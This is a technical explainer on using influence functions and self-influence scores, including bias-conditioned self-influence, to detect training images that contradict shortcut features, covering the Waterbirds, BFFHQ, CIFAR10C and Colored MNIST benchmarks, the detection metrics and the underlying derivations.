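# Detecting bias-conflicting training examples with influence scores

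## Shortcuts, the examples that contradict them, and the test datasets

Image classifiers often learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. For example, most photographs of seabirds show the bird over water, and a few show it over land. A neural network trained on such photographs to tell seabirds from forest birds can classify most of them correctly from the background alone, but it will then tend to mistake a pelican on dry land for a forest bird. The few photographs of seabirds over land contradict the shortcut. Developers could use them to repair the model, but usually nobody has recorded which ones they are. Detection methods therefore give every training example a score and flag those with the highest scores. Some of these scores come from influence functions, which estimate how a small change in one training example's weight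 would change the loss on another example.

### Aligned and conflicting examples

*A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (Jung, Song et al., 2024) represents an image as X = (S, B, O), where S is the task signal (e.g. a bird), B is the shortcut feature (e.g. the background) and O is everything else. The label Y takes one of C values, and each class y has a typical signal s_y and a typical shortcut value b_y. In a biased dataset, the two occur together with a high probability, P(B = b_y | S = s_y) = p_y, where p_y is at least 1/C. An example is bias-aligned if it has both the signal and the shortcut value typical of its class, and bias-conflicting otherwise. A model that has learned the shortcut predicts from P(Y | B), which gives nearly the same answers on the training set as the P(Y | S) used by a model that has learned the task.

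Taken literally, "otherwise" also covers a gull with the wrong label, since its signal is not that of its class. This issue mostly doesn't arise in the benchmarks, because they start from clean labels. People use "conflicting example" to mean something closer to Jung and colleagues' illustration of a seagull in a desert, where the bird is normal and correctly labelled but the place is unusual.

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, call an example aligned if a rule that uses only the shortcut classifies it correctly, and conflicting otherwise. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, instead divide the share of a class that has some shortcut value by the share of the whole dataset that has it. A combination of class and shortcut value is aligned if this ratio is above 1 and conflicting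 if it is below 1. In Waterbirds, the standard bird benchmark, 95% of waterbirds have a water background, compared with about 26% of all images, which gives a ratio of 3.67. The three definitions select the same images when the data is strongly biased but differ when the bias is weak, as in Corrupted CIFAR-10, discussed below.

The minority fraction is the share of training examples that are conflicting. In most of the experiments it lies between 0.5% and 5%.

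### Why ordinary training finds the shortcut

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the training set. If 95% of the images are aligned, a rule that uses only the background classifies 95% of the training set correctly, and the images that could correct this rule carry 5% of the weight in the average loss.

Frequency explains why the shortcut is attractive, but not why a network relies on it when the bird itself predicts the label even better. Nam and colleagues found that it also matters how easy the shortcut is to learn. They trained networks on coloured digits in which colour and digit matched 99% of the time, and tested them on a set where the two were unrelated. Networks trained to name the digit were 50.3% accurate, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on data without the correlation. When the task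 was to name the colour, with the digit as the potential shortcut, the correlation did almost no harm (99.97% compared with 100%). The same data produced a shortcut in only one direction because colour is easier to learn than shape.

Networks also learn the easier feature first. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a network on Waterbirds for a single pass over the data and measured test accuracy of 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst combination of bird and background. A rule that used only the background would score 95% and 0%, so after one pass the network was relying almost entirely on the background. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including the waterbirds on land, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and only 60.0% on the worst group, so it had apparently memorized many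 of the exceptions without learning much from them.

A list of training errors is empty at the end of training, so it can't be used to find conflicting examples. If every picture had a shortcut label recording its background, one could find the exceptions by cross-tabulating background against species. But shortcut labels are expensive, and one has to know the shortcut before asking for them. To build a dataset of actions that go with places (climbing with rock walls, diving with underwater scenes), Nam and colleagues paid workers to answer up to three yes-or-no questions about each picture and draw a box around the clue to the place. The finished dataset has 2,595 images. The questions worked only because the researchers had already decided that place was the shortcut. Detection without shortcut labels is meant for cases where nobody has decided what the shortcut is.

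### Teaching a shortcut and contradicting it

The examples responsible for the shortcut and the examples that stand out because of it are opposite groups, but they are easy to confuse.

A network learns the shortcut from aligned examples. In Waterbirds, it comes to associate forest with landbirds because 3,498 of the 4,795 training images show a landbird in front of a forest. Conflicting examples are the evidence against the shortcut. Without them, the background would predict the label perfectly, and nothing in the data would favour using the bird over the background.

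Suppose a trained network classifies a pelican in a bamboo forest as a landbird. Influence functions can find the training images that pushed it towards this error, which should be landbirds in forests. They can also find the training images that count against the error, which are mostly other waterbirds on land. A claim to have found "the examples behind the bias" could therefore refer to either group. The usual terms do not resolve this ambiguity. Jung and colleagues describe aligned samples as "biased" and conflicting ones as "unbiased", so an ordinary picture of a gull at sea counts as a biased sample.

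The aligned examples are also valid training data. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out that these examples contain most of the variety in the task signal, such as thick, narrow and tilted digits, because there are far more of them. Discarding them would remove the shortcut, but also much of the information about the task.

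### The four benchmarks

Most of the evidence on detection comes from four image datasets. In each, the researchers know the shortcut label of every training image, hide it from the detector, and use it afterwards to check the detector's results.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Classes | Training images | Minority fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 10 | about 55,000 | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5% |
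| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (CIFAR10C) | object | type of image corruption | 10 | about 45,000 | 0.5% to 90% |
| Biased FFHQ (BFFHQ) | young or old | gender | 2 | 19,200 | 0.5% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 2 | 4,795 | 5% |

**Waterbirds** is an artificial version of the seabird example. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lake, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. Species such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and mallards count as waterbirds, and all others count as landbirds. In the training set, 5% of each class has the wrong background, which gives roughly 240 conflicting images, only 56 of them waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

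**Biased FFHQ** consists of portrait photographs labeled young (ages 10 to 29) or old (40 to 59). Nearly all the young faces are women and nearly all the old ones are men. Lee and colleagues, who assembled the dataset, left 96 conflicting images of young men and old women among the 19,200. Unlike digits, age is a matter of degree, and some of the 96 are much clearer counterexamples than others.

**Corrupted CIFAR-10** applies one of ten corruptions, such as fog, frost or pixelation, to small photographs of ten kinds of object. Each class has its own usual corruption. Jung and colleagues use this dataset for their widest range of minority fractions, up to 90%. An image that gets its corruption at random has a one in ten chance of getting the usual one for its class, so a dataset in which 90% of the images are "conflicting" has no shortcut. Under the frequency definition of Dharmasiri and colleagues,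 every ratio in that dataset equals 1, and no image is aligned or conflicting. At 70%, most images are conflicting but there is still a shortcut, because the usual corruption covers 30% of a class and each of the others covers under 8%. In a balanced two-class dataset, the shortcut disappears at 50%. Test accuracy under ordinary training rose as the bias weakened, from 20.5% at a minority fraction of 0.5% to 40.2% at 5% and 76.0% at 90%.

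The papers use different lists of corruptions. Jung and colleagues use the first of two lists from Nam and colleagues, while Lee and colleagues drew up a third. The choice of list affects scores considerably. In Lee and colleagues' tables, the method from *Learning from Failure* scores 33.1% on their own list and 41.5% on Nam and colleagues' first list, both at 1%.

The name **Colored MNIST** covers several different tasks. In the version used for detection, each of the ten handwritten digits is assigned its own colour, and most images have their digit's colour while a small share have one of the other nine. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses two classes (digits 0 to 4 against 5 to 9) and two colours, and flips a random 25% of the labels so that colour predicts the label better than the digit does. A detector tested on that version would be run on data with both wrong labels and conflicting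 colours. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) and *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) use five classes, each a pair of digits. A citation is not enough to identify the version. For example, Dharmasiri and colleagues credit *Invariant Risk Minimization* for a dataset with ten digits and ten colours.

Even within the ten-class version the numbers do not carry over from paper to paper. At a minority fraction of 1%, ordinary training gives 50.3% in Nam and colleagues, 52.1% in Lee and colleagues and 86.5% in Jung and colleagues. The first two used a small fully connected network and the third a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, which is probably most of the difference. The nominal fractions are slightly off as well. Lee and colleagues count 249 conflicting images in their 0.5% version and 2,449 in their 5% version, out of 55,000, about a tenth fewer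 than the names promise. (Recolouring at random from all ten colours would have that effect, since one digit in ten would get its own colour back.)

### Measuring the model

Average accuracy hides a model's reliance on a shortcut whenever the test set has the same correlation as the training set. The usual remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among groups defined by each combination of label and shortcut value. Waterbirds has four such groups, and the figures above are its average accuracy (97.3%) and worst-group accuracy (60.0%).

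*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for Group DRO, a training method that minimizes the loss of the worst group and needs the shortcut label of every training image. Just Train Twice, which needs shortcut labels only for a validation set, reaches 86.7%.

Jung and colleagues report accuracy on a balanced test set for Colored MNIST and CIFAR10C, and on conflicting images alone for BFFHQ. Lee and colleagues chose to test BFFHQ this way because half of a balanced test set would be aligned, and a model that ignored age and followed the shortcut would classify that half correctly. A classifier that followed the shortcut perfectly would score 10% on the balanced ten-class sets and 0% on the BFFHQ test set or in the worst group of Waterbirds. The 53.5% that Jung and colleagues report for ordinary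 training on BFFHQ is close to random guessing, but well above the 0% that the shortcut alone would give.

### Measuring the detector

Detection precision is the share of flagged examples that are conflicting, and recall is the share of conflicting examples that the method flags. Jung and colleagues sort the training set by score and flag exactly as many examples as are truly conflicting, which for BFFHQ means the top 96. This makes precision and recall equal, and "precision" refers to this shared value from here on unless stated otherwise. The method is a fair way to compare scores, but it relies on a count that users without shortcut labels don't have. In practice, the cut-off limits both measures however good the score is. Flagging 200 BFFHQ images caps precision at 48%, and flagging 20 caps recall at 21%.

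Recall deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a detector that finds only a handful of conflicting examples, even with perfect precision, may not find enough for the repair. Lee and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST with conflicting examples from either the 5% or the 1% dataset, and varied how often they appeared in each training batch. Test accuracy was 78.0% with the larger pool at only 2 conflicting images in a batch of 256, but 67.2% with the smaller pool making up half of every batch. Repeating a few conflicting examples many times was worse than showing a wider variety of them rarely.

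Average precision does not require a cut-off. It is the mean of the precision values at each position in the ranked list where a conflicting example appears. Dharmasiri and colleagues use it and note that a random ordering gives an average precision equal to the overall share of conflicting examples.

Precision has the same baseline, so a precision figure means little on its own. Lift is precision divided by the minority fraction, which is the precision of random picking. The table shows the lift of a detector with 50% precision and of a perfect detector at several minority fractions.

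| Minority fraction | Lift at 50% precision | Highest possible lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100 | 200 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 10 | 20 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The 0.5% version of CIFAR10C that Lee and colleagues built has 228 bias-conflicting images among about 45,000. Flagging 228 images at random would catch about one of them, while a detector that flags 228 with 50% precision would catch 114. If half the images were bias-conflicting, random flagging would also have about 50% precision.

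Average precision can be higher on the dataset where detection works less well. Dharmasiri and colleagues scored examples by how often a network learned and then forgot them during training. This score reached an average precision of 35.9% on MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and 23.9% on Waterbirds. Random ordering gives 30.4% on MetaShift and 4.7% on Waterbirds, so the score was barely better than chance on MetaShift and about five times better on Waterbirds. Lift, the ratio of a score's precision to chance, is also hard to compare across datasets because it cannot exceed one divided by the minority fraction. A lift of 2 is poor when the minority is 0.5% of the data and perfect when it is 50%.

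## How self-influence is computed and what it measures

Self-influence estimates how much a model's loss on a training image would rise if the model were trained without it. In the Waterbirds dataset, the rise should be close to zero for a gull over the sea, because the model can learn the same thing from about a thousand similar images. It should be larger for a pelican in a bamboo forest, because only 55 other training images show a waterbird on land, and a model trained without the pelican image may well misclassify it.

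### From retraining to a formula

Leave-one-out retraining measures this directly by removing one example, training again, and comparing the two models' losses on the removed example. For Waterbirds this would take 4,795 extra training runs, one per image. The result would also be noisy, since two runs on identical data with different random seeds give somewhat different models. Another option is to train many models on random subsets and compare those that had the image with those that did not. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021) report in *Scaling Up Influence Functions* that this can take up to thousands of runs.

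Influence functions avoid the retraining by using calculus to estimate its effect. Frank Hampel introduced them in 1974 in robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few unusual observations don't change much. According to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), Jaeckel had developed a closely related tool, the infinitesimal jackknife, two years earlier while estimating standard errors. For decades people used such methods on small linear models (one classic paper has 24 observations and 10 parameters). *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions to modern machine learning, including neural networks.

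The derivation uses a gradient and a Hessian. The gradient of a loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter increases slightly. The Hessian is a square table of the rates at which the gradient changes, which describe the curvature of the loss. The higher the curvature, the more a given change in the parameters raises the loss.

We write ℓ(z, θ) for the loss on example z with parameters θ, T(θ) for the total loss over the training set, θ* for the parameters that minimize T, and H for the Hessian of T at θ*.

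1. Give example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimizes T(θ) + ε·ℓ(z, θ). Call the new optimum θ_ε. Setting ε = −1 removes the example entirely.
2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇T(θ_ε) + ε·∇ℓ(z, θ_ε) = 0.
3. The new optimum is close to the old one, where ∇T was zero, so ∇T(θ_ε) is approximately H(θ_ε − θ*). Substituting this and dropping terms in ε² gives θ_ε − θ* ≈ −ε·H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ*).
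4. A small move of the parameters changes the loss on another example z′ by the gradient of that loss times the move. The change is therefore −ε·∇ℓ(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*).
5. With ε = −1, the estimated rise in the loss on z′ when z is missing is

influence(z, z′) = ∇ℓ(z′, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The gradient on the right is the pull that z exerts on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts this pull into a distance, far in flat directions and short in steep ones, and the gradient on the left converts the distance into a change of loss. Self-influence is the case where both examples are the same:

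self-influence(z) = ∇ℓ(z, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

The formula is easy to check on a model that is a single number fitted to 100 measurements, with half the squared distance as the loss. The best fit is the average, say 10. A measurement of 16 has a gradient of −6, and the Hessian of the total loss is 100, so its self-influence is 36/100 = 0.36. Removing that measurement moves the average to 9.94 and raises the measurement's loss by 0.37, from 18 to 18.37.

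Papers define influence scores with different signs and scales. Koh and Liang measure the effect of adding weight to a training example, which puts a minus sign in front of the formula. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that a positive value then marks the example as harmful. Koh and Liang also use the Hessian of the average loss, which multiplies every score by the number of training examples. Jung and colleagues use the total loss and also define influence through added weight, but their formula has the plus sign that belongs to removing an example. Sorting by absolute value gives the same self-influence ranking under all of these conventions.

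The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, so the estimates contain errors. Even so, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small network that had not converged. A common repair, damping, adds a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian. It is often combined with the Gauss-Newton approximation, a version of the Hessian without negative curvature. Without such a repair, self-influence can be negative, which would mean that the model fits an image better when it hasn't trained on it.

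The other obstacle is the Hessian's size. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian would have more than 100 trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid computing the full matrix. Multiplying a Hessian by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient, and they use many such multiplications to compute the product of H⁻¹ and a vector. Jung and colleagues compute the gradient and the Hessian for the last layer only, which has about 5,000 parameters in a ten-class ResNet-18. This treats the rest of the network as a fixed function from images to features, and the last layer as a logistic regression on those features.

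### Squared error times leverage

For logistic regression with two classes, self-influence splits into two factors. Code the label y as +1 or −1, let x be the features and w the weights, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The margin is m = y·wᵀx, which equals log(p/(1 − p)). It is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − p)·y·x, and the Hessian is the sum of p(1 − p)·xxᵀ over all training examples. Koh and Liang write out the influence between two different examples in this model. Setting the examples equal (and using the sign and scale above) gives

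self-influence = (1 − p)² × xᵀH⁻¹x

The factor (1 − p)² is the squared prediction error. It runs from 0 for an example that the model classifies correctly with complete confidence to 1 for one that it gets completely wrong. The factor xᵀH⁻¹x is the leverage, which measures how unusual the features are. If many other examples share the features of x, moving the weights in that direction would raise the loss on all of them, so the curvature is high and the leverage is low. If few do, x itself supplies most of the curvature in that direction, and the leverage is high. Statisticians usually multiply xᵀH⁻¹x by p(1 − p), which keeps the leverage between 0 and 1. With ten classes, the error becomes a list of ten numbers and self-influence only approximately separates into error and leverage, but the two factors can be interpreted in the same way.

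Koh and Liang tested how leaving out either the error term or the inverse Hessian changes the computed influence on a test image. Their model distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, and the test image was a 7. Without the error term, many training images that had almost no influence appeared to have a lot. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every training 1 appeared harmful, although many of the images that were actually harmful were 7s.

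Koh and Liang also show the effect of leverage in medical data. They trained a logistic regression to predict hospital readmission for about 20,000 diabetic patients, after deleting all but four of the children. Three of those four had been readmitted. The model then wrongly classified many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influences on the prediction for one misclassified child, each of the four training children had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

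The older use of self-influence is finding wrong labels. Suppose somebody has labelled a picture of a dog as a cat. A model trained without this picture would call it a dog, so its loss on the label "cat" would be high. If the picture were correctly labelled, the loss would be low even without it in the training set. Koh and Liang tried this on 4,147 training emails marked as spam or not spam. They flipped a random 10% of the labels and simulated a person checking emails in order of self-influence and correcting the flipped ones. Checking in this order found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest loss first, and much faster than checking at random.

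A mislabelled image of a dog usually has the same features as other dog images, so its score comes mostly from the model's error. A bias-conflicting image of a bird can score high on both error and unusual features, because a model that relies on the background misclassifies it and its combination of bird and background is rare. Jung and colleagues applied self-influence to shortcut learning because of this similarity between mislabelled and bias-conflicting examples, which are both minorities in the training data.

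### An illustration with 100 examples

A hypothetical training set has 100 examples with two features, the shortcut and the task signal, each coded +1 or −1. Both features agree with the label in the 95 aligned examples, but only the task signal agrees with it in the 5 conflicting examples. Examples within a group differ only in which of the two classes they belong to.

The two groups lie at right angles to each other in feature space, so each group alone supplies the curvature in its own direction. The leverage of an example in a group of N is therefore 1/(N·p(1 − p)). Multiplying by the squared error (1 − p)² leaves (1 − p)/(N·p), and since p/(1 − p) is the exponential of the margin,

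self-influence = exp(−margin) / group size

A model with a weight of 2 on the shortcut and 0 on the task signal has margins of +2 for aligned examples and −2 for conflicting ones. A model that has learned the task signal, with a weight of 3 on it and 1 on the shortcut, has margins of +4 and +2.

| | Shortcut only | Task signal learned |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of correct label, aligned | 88% | 98% |
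| Probability of correct label, conflicting | 12% | 88% |
| Self-influence, aligned | 0.0014 | 0.0002 |
| Self-influence, conflicting | 1.48 | 0.027 |
| Ratio of the self-influences | 1,037 | 140 |
| Part of the ratio due to squared error | 55 | 44 |
| Part of the ratio due to leverage | 19 | 3.2 |

(Neither model is at a minimum. Nothing in this data stops the weights from growing forever, so these are snapshots from the middle of training.)

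In the shortcut-only model, the leverage ratio of 19 is 95 divided by 5. Leverage accounts for most of the later fall in the overall ratio, even though the groups have not changed size, because the Hessian contains the term p(1 − p). An example that the model classifies very confidently adds almost no curvature, since its loss barely changes when the weights move a little. Once the model is 98% sure of the aligned examples, 95 of them add only about as much curvature as 16 examples at 88% would.

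### Why hard examples can hide the gap

A ratio of 140 is still large enough in the illustration, where the five conflicting examples take the top five places under either model. But in real data, examples within a group vary. Some waterbirds over water are blurred, half hidden or of a species that looks like a landbird, and the model predicts their labels with less confidence.

Suppose one aligned example is harder than the rest but has the same leverage as the others in its group. In the shortcut-only model, that leverage is 0.10. The squared error cannot exceed 1, so the example's self-influence cannot exceed 0.10, far below the conflicting examples' 1.48. After the model has learned the task signal, the leverage of an aligned example is 0.60, while the conflicting examples' self-influence is only 0.027. The hard aligned example now matches that score once the model's probability for its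 correct label drops to 79%, even though the model still classifies it correctly and fairly confidently. Hard images also tend to have less common features, which raises their leverage and increases the overlap between the two groups' scores.

The imbalance between the groups makes the problem even worse. If 5 of the 95 aligned examples are that hard or harder, they can fill all five flagged places. Biased FFHQ has 19,104 aligned portraits and 96 conflicting ones, so the hardest half a percent or so of the aligned portraits could fill all 96 flagged places if they outranked the rest. The ratio of 140 describes the typical aligned example, which doesn't affect the top of the list.

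The kind of difficulty matters too. An unusual background, such as a lake that resembles a field, could mislead a model that looks only at the background, but a blurred bird is no harder for that model than a sharp one.

### Cheaper scores of the same family

Several other scores use the same gradients and treat the curvature differently.

The **gradient norm** is the length of an example's loss gradient, computed at one trained model. Schioppa and colleagues note that replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix reduces influence to a dot product of two gradients. For self-influence, the two gradients are the same, so the result is the squared gradient norm. In a logistic last layer, the norm equals the prediction error times the length of the feature vector. The norm does not account for leverage, so an example with rare features scores the same as one with common features if their prediction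 errors and feature vector lengths are equal.

**TracIn**, introduced by Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, measures influence over the actual training run rather than a hypothetical new one. It adds up the changes in the loss on z′ each time training uses example z. To first order, each change is the learning rate times the dot product of the loss gradients at z and z′. The practical version evaluates this product only at a few saved checkpoints, so an example's TracIn score on itself is a weighted sum of its squared gradient norms over the course of training. TracIn requires neither a Hessian nor a model trained to a minimum of the loss. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the exact version unrealistically assumes plain gradient descent with one example per step, and that the checkpoint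 version ignores training between checkpoints. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list this as a possible source of error.

Pruthi and colleagues prefer tracing to removal partly because deleting one of several copies of a training example changes nothing, even though the copies together matter. This is the same effect as the division by group size in the illustration. It is a defect when attributing a prediction to its causes, but it is useful for detecting a minority because it lowers the scores of examples that resemble many others.

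TracIn did well at finding wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the uncorrupted original of CIFAR10C, to the most plausible wrong class. With both methods restricted to the last layer, the first 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. The final network had fitted 99.6% of its training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Influence functions used only this final model, which had little training error left, while TracIn also used earlier checkpoints. This probably explains part of the difference.

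**TRAK** (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) treats the whole network as a logistic regression. It approximates the margin as a linear function of the parameters, uses each example's margin gradient as its features, and shortens these gradients with a random projection. It then applies Pregibon's (1981) leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, averages over several models trained on random subsets, and sets small scores to zero. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) uses TRAK to trace errors on a validation set and averages over 100 models. For an example paired with itself, the core of the formula is leverage times error. The error is not squared, because TRAK estimates the effect on the margin, not on the loss. TRAK omits the p(1 − p) weights in the Hessian and a correction for examples with very high leverage, because Park and colleagues found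 that neither changed the estimates much.

**Arnoldi-based influence**, from Schioppa and colleagues, uses only part of the Hessian. The Arnoldi iteration repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the Hessian, which brings out the directions with the strongest curvature. The method stores the top few dozen or so for use with every example and ignores the rest. Inverting the Hessian then only requires dividing by a few numbers, and Schioppa and colleagues could run the method on networks with 300 million parameters. It leaves out the flat directions, which the inverse magnifies most.

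The illustration shows how these omissions could affect conflicting examples. The table gives the probability of the correct label at which a hard aligned example would have the same self-influence as the conflicting ones, again holding its leverage at its group's value.

| Score | Shortcut only | Task signal learned |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | never | 79% |
| TRAK's formula, one model | never | never |
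| Gradient norm, or TracIn with one checkpoint | 12% | 88% |
| Arnoldi, keeping one direction of two | any | any |

The gradient norm depends only on the model's error here, so an aligned example scores as high as a conflicting one when the model does equally badly on both. TRAK's formula works best because it omits the weights p(1 − p), so the leverage ratio stays at 19 however confident the model becomes. With real images the advantage would be smaller, since hard images have unusual features of their own. Arnoldi fails completely in this extreme case because it keeps only the direction with the strongest curvature, which is the one the aligned examples share. The gradients of the conflicting examples lie entirely in the discarded direction, so their scores are exactly zero.

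Schioppa and colleagues discard flat directions because the curvature along them is hard to estimate, and dividing by a small number that is slightly wrong gives a large error. When they searched for wrong labels using a network small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian, Arnoldi with enough directions did better than the exact version. They attributed this to curvatures close to zero.

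Another comparison of the scores used a larger network trained on handwritten digits, with 20% of the images randomly relabelled. Self-influence with a close approximation of the full inverse Hessian reached an average precision of 95.0% in 4,900 seconds. TracIn reached 98.7% in 42 seconds with ten checkpoints, and 94.0% in 5 seconds with only the last one. Arnoldi reached 84.0% with ten directions and 92.9% with a hundred, in under 2 seconds after the directions had been computed.

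Curvature therefore added very little in that test. This is expected for random wrong labels, because they fall on images with ordinary features, where leverage contributes little. But bias-conflicting images also have unusual features, and Schioppa and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to finding biases in data.

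## Why the detector is trained to be biased

Jung and colleagues first applied self-influence to normally trained models, where its precision was mostly below 25% across the benchmarks. A precision of 20% is still 40 times that of random picking when the minority fraction is 0.5%, and 4 times when it is 5%. But four out of five flagged images would then be bias-aligned, and a repair that trained on them would mostly teach the model the shortcut again.

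They attribute the failure to a difference between conflicting and mislabelled examples. A picture of a dog mislabelled "cat" contains nothing that supports its label, but a conflicting example, such as a seagull in a desert, still looks like a seagull. A normally trained network learns some of what seagulls look like from the many pictures of them over water, so it can classify the desert seagull partly from the bird's appearance.

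On this account, the low score is accurate. Removing the desert gull from the training set would raise the loss on it only a little, so a more exact Hessian or even actual retraining would also give a low score. The remedy therefore has to change the model used to compute the score. Jung and colleagues train a separate detector to rely as much as possible on the shortcut and learn as little as possible about the task. They train it only briefly, with a loss that favours easy examples. They call self-influence on this detector bias-conditioned self-influence (BCSI).

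### Stopping early

Brief training works because networks learn a shortcut before the task when the shortcut is easier. Nam and colleagues tracked the training loss of aligned and conflicting examples separately. The aligned loss fell quickly towards zero. The conflicting loss rose at first and began to fall only once the aligned loss was nearly zero. When they swapped the two features, so that the shortcut was harder to learn than the task, the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

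The same asymmetry appears in medical images. In *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), a network trained to recognize a health condition learned to use the source of the X-rays as a shortcut, but a network trained on the same data to recognize the source showed almost no sign of using the health condition.

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, looked at the bird and background features separately in Waterbirds. Every few epochs (passes over the training data), they gave a ResNet-50 the full images of landbirds on land, the birds alone and the backgrounds alone. The model's outputs settled much faster for the backgrounds than for the birds.

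Jung and colleagues found that this order matters for detection. On CIFAR10C with minority fractions of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, the precision of plain self-influence fell significantly as training went on. They therefore compute the score from the parameters θ_t after a small number of epochs t, with the Hessian H_t at the same point:

BCSI(z) = ∇ℓ(z, θ_t)ᵀ H_t⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ_t)

This is the self-influence formula from before, but a network trained for five epochs is usually not at the minimum that the formula assumes. BCSI is therefore a doubtful estimate of the effect of training the detector without z. It makes more sense as squared error times leverage, measured on a model that relies on the shortcut. Stopping early does not make scores negative, because Jung and colleagues use only the last layer, where the cross-entropy loss never curves downward.

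Training can also stop too early. A network that has barely trained gives all images similar probabilities, so its errors carry little information about the shortcut. Jung and colleagues varied the number of epochs and measured the accuracy of the repaired model. One epoch was too few, but training for 3 to 11 epochs gave similar results.

### When a network learns the shortcut first

Fazla and Hashemi prove a condition under which this early period exists. They consider two classes, with the label y and the shortcut value a each coded as +1 or −1. A share α of the training examples is aligned (a = y), so the minority fraction is 1 − α. A feature's strength is how much a training step on one example moves the output for other examples with the same feature. The task signal has strength β_c and the shortcut has strength β_s.

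Theorem 1 in Fazla and Hashemi applies if

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

For a period from the start of training, then, the loss at the average margin over random initializations is below log 2 (about 0.69) for every aligned example and above log 2 for every conflicting one. A loss of log 2 corresponds to a 50% probability for the correct label, so the squared error in the logistic formula for self-influence would be below 0.25 for aligned examples and above 0.25 for conflicting ones, before accounting for leverage.

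The proof compares how fast the margins move at the start:

1. Before training, the average margin of every example is zero, so every example has a loss of log 2.
2. All training examples agree about the task signal. Learning it raises every margin at a rate of β_c/2.
3. Aligned and conflicting examples disagree about the shortcut, and their net effect is α − (1 − α) = 2α − 1. Learning the shortcut raises aligned margins at a rate of β_s(2α − 1)/2 and lowers conflicting margins at the same rate.
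4. Aligned margins therefore always rise. Conflicting margins move at a rate of β_c/2 − β_s(2α − 1)/2, which is negative exactly when the condition holds.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the network is in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealization in which the network is infinitely wide and its outputs evolve according to a fixed measure of similarity between examples. The outputs must average zero before training. The network must also be the sum of two parts that share no parameters, one receiving only the task signal and the other only the shortcut, and each feature must have the same strength in every example. A ResNet-18 meets none of these assumptions exactly. In particular, it uses the same filters for birds and backgrounds. I would treat the theorem as an explanation of the mechanism, not as a guarantee for real detectors.

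Fazla and Hashemi also trained a linear model on artificial data with two inputs, β_c·y and β_s·a, while varying α and the ratio of the strengths. The highest loss among conflicting examples changed as the condition predicts. The match can only be approximate, because the strengths in the theorem correspond to β_c² and β_s². Multiplying an input of a linear model by β multiplies its effect on learning by β².

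Since 2α − 1 is at most 1, a shortcut can't meet the condition through frequency alone. It also has to be stronger than the task signal, by the margin shown in the table.

| Minority fraction | Required ratio of shortcut strength to task strength |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | more than 1.01 |
| 5% | more than 1.11 |
| 20% | more than 1.67 |
| 40% | more than 5 |
| 50% | no ratio is enough |

In the earlier illustration with 95 aligned and 5 conflicting examples, both features had the same strength, so the condition narrowly fails (0.9 against 1).

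When the bias is too mild to meet the condition, conflicting margins also rise from the first step, but more slowly. The two rates still differ by β_s(2α − 1), so conflicting examples have higher loss on average, but both groups have losses below log 2. An aligned example that is a little harder than the rest can have the same loss as a conflicting one. As the minority fraction approaches 50%, the difference between the rates goes to zero.

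A second version of the analysis lets the strengths of the shortcut and the task signal vary between examples. The loss of a conflicting example then rises at first only if its shortcut is strong enough relative to its task signal, and the threshold depends on the whole dataset. Some conflicting examples, such as a photo in which a pelican fills most of the frame and hides the forest behind it, can therefore look like aligned ones from the start of training.

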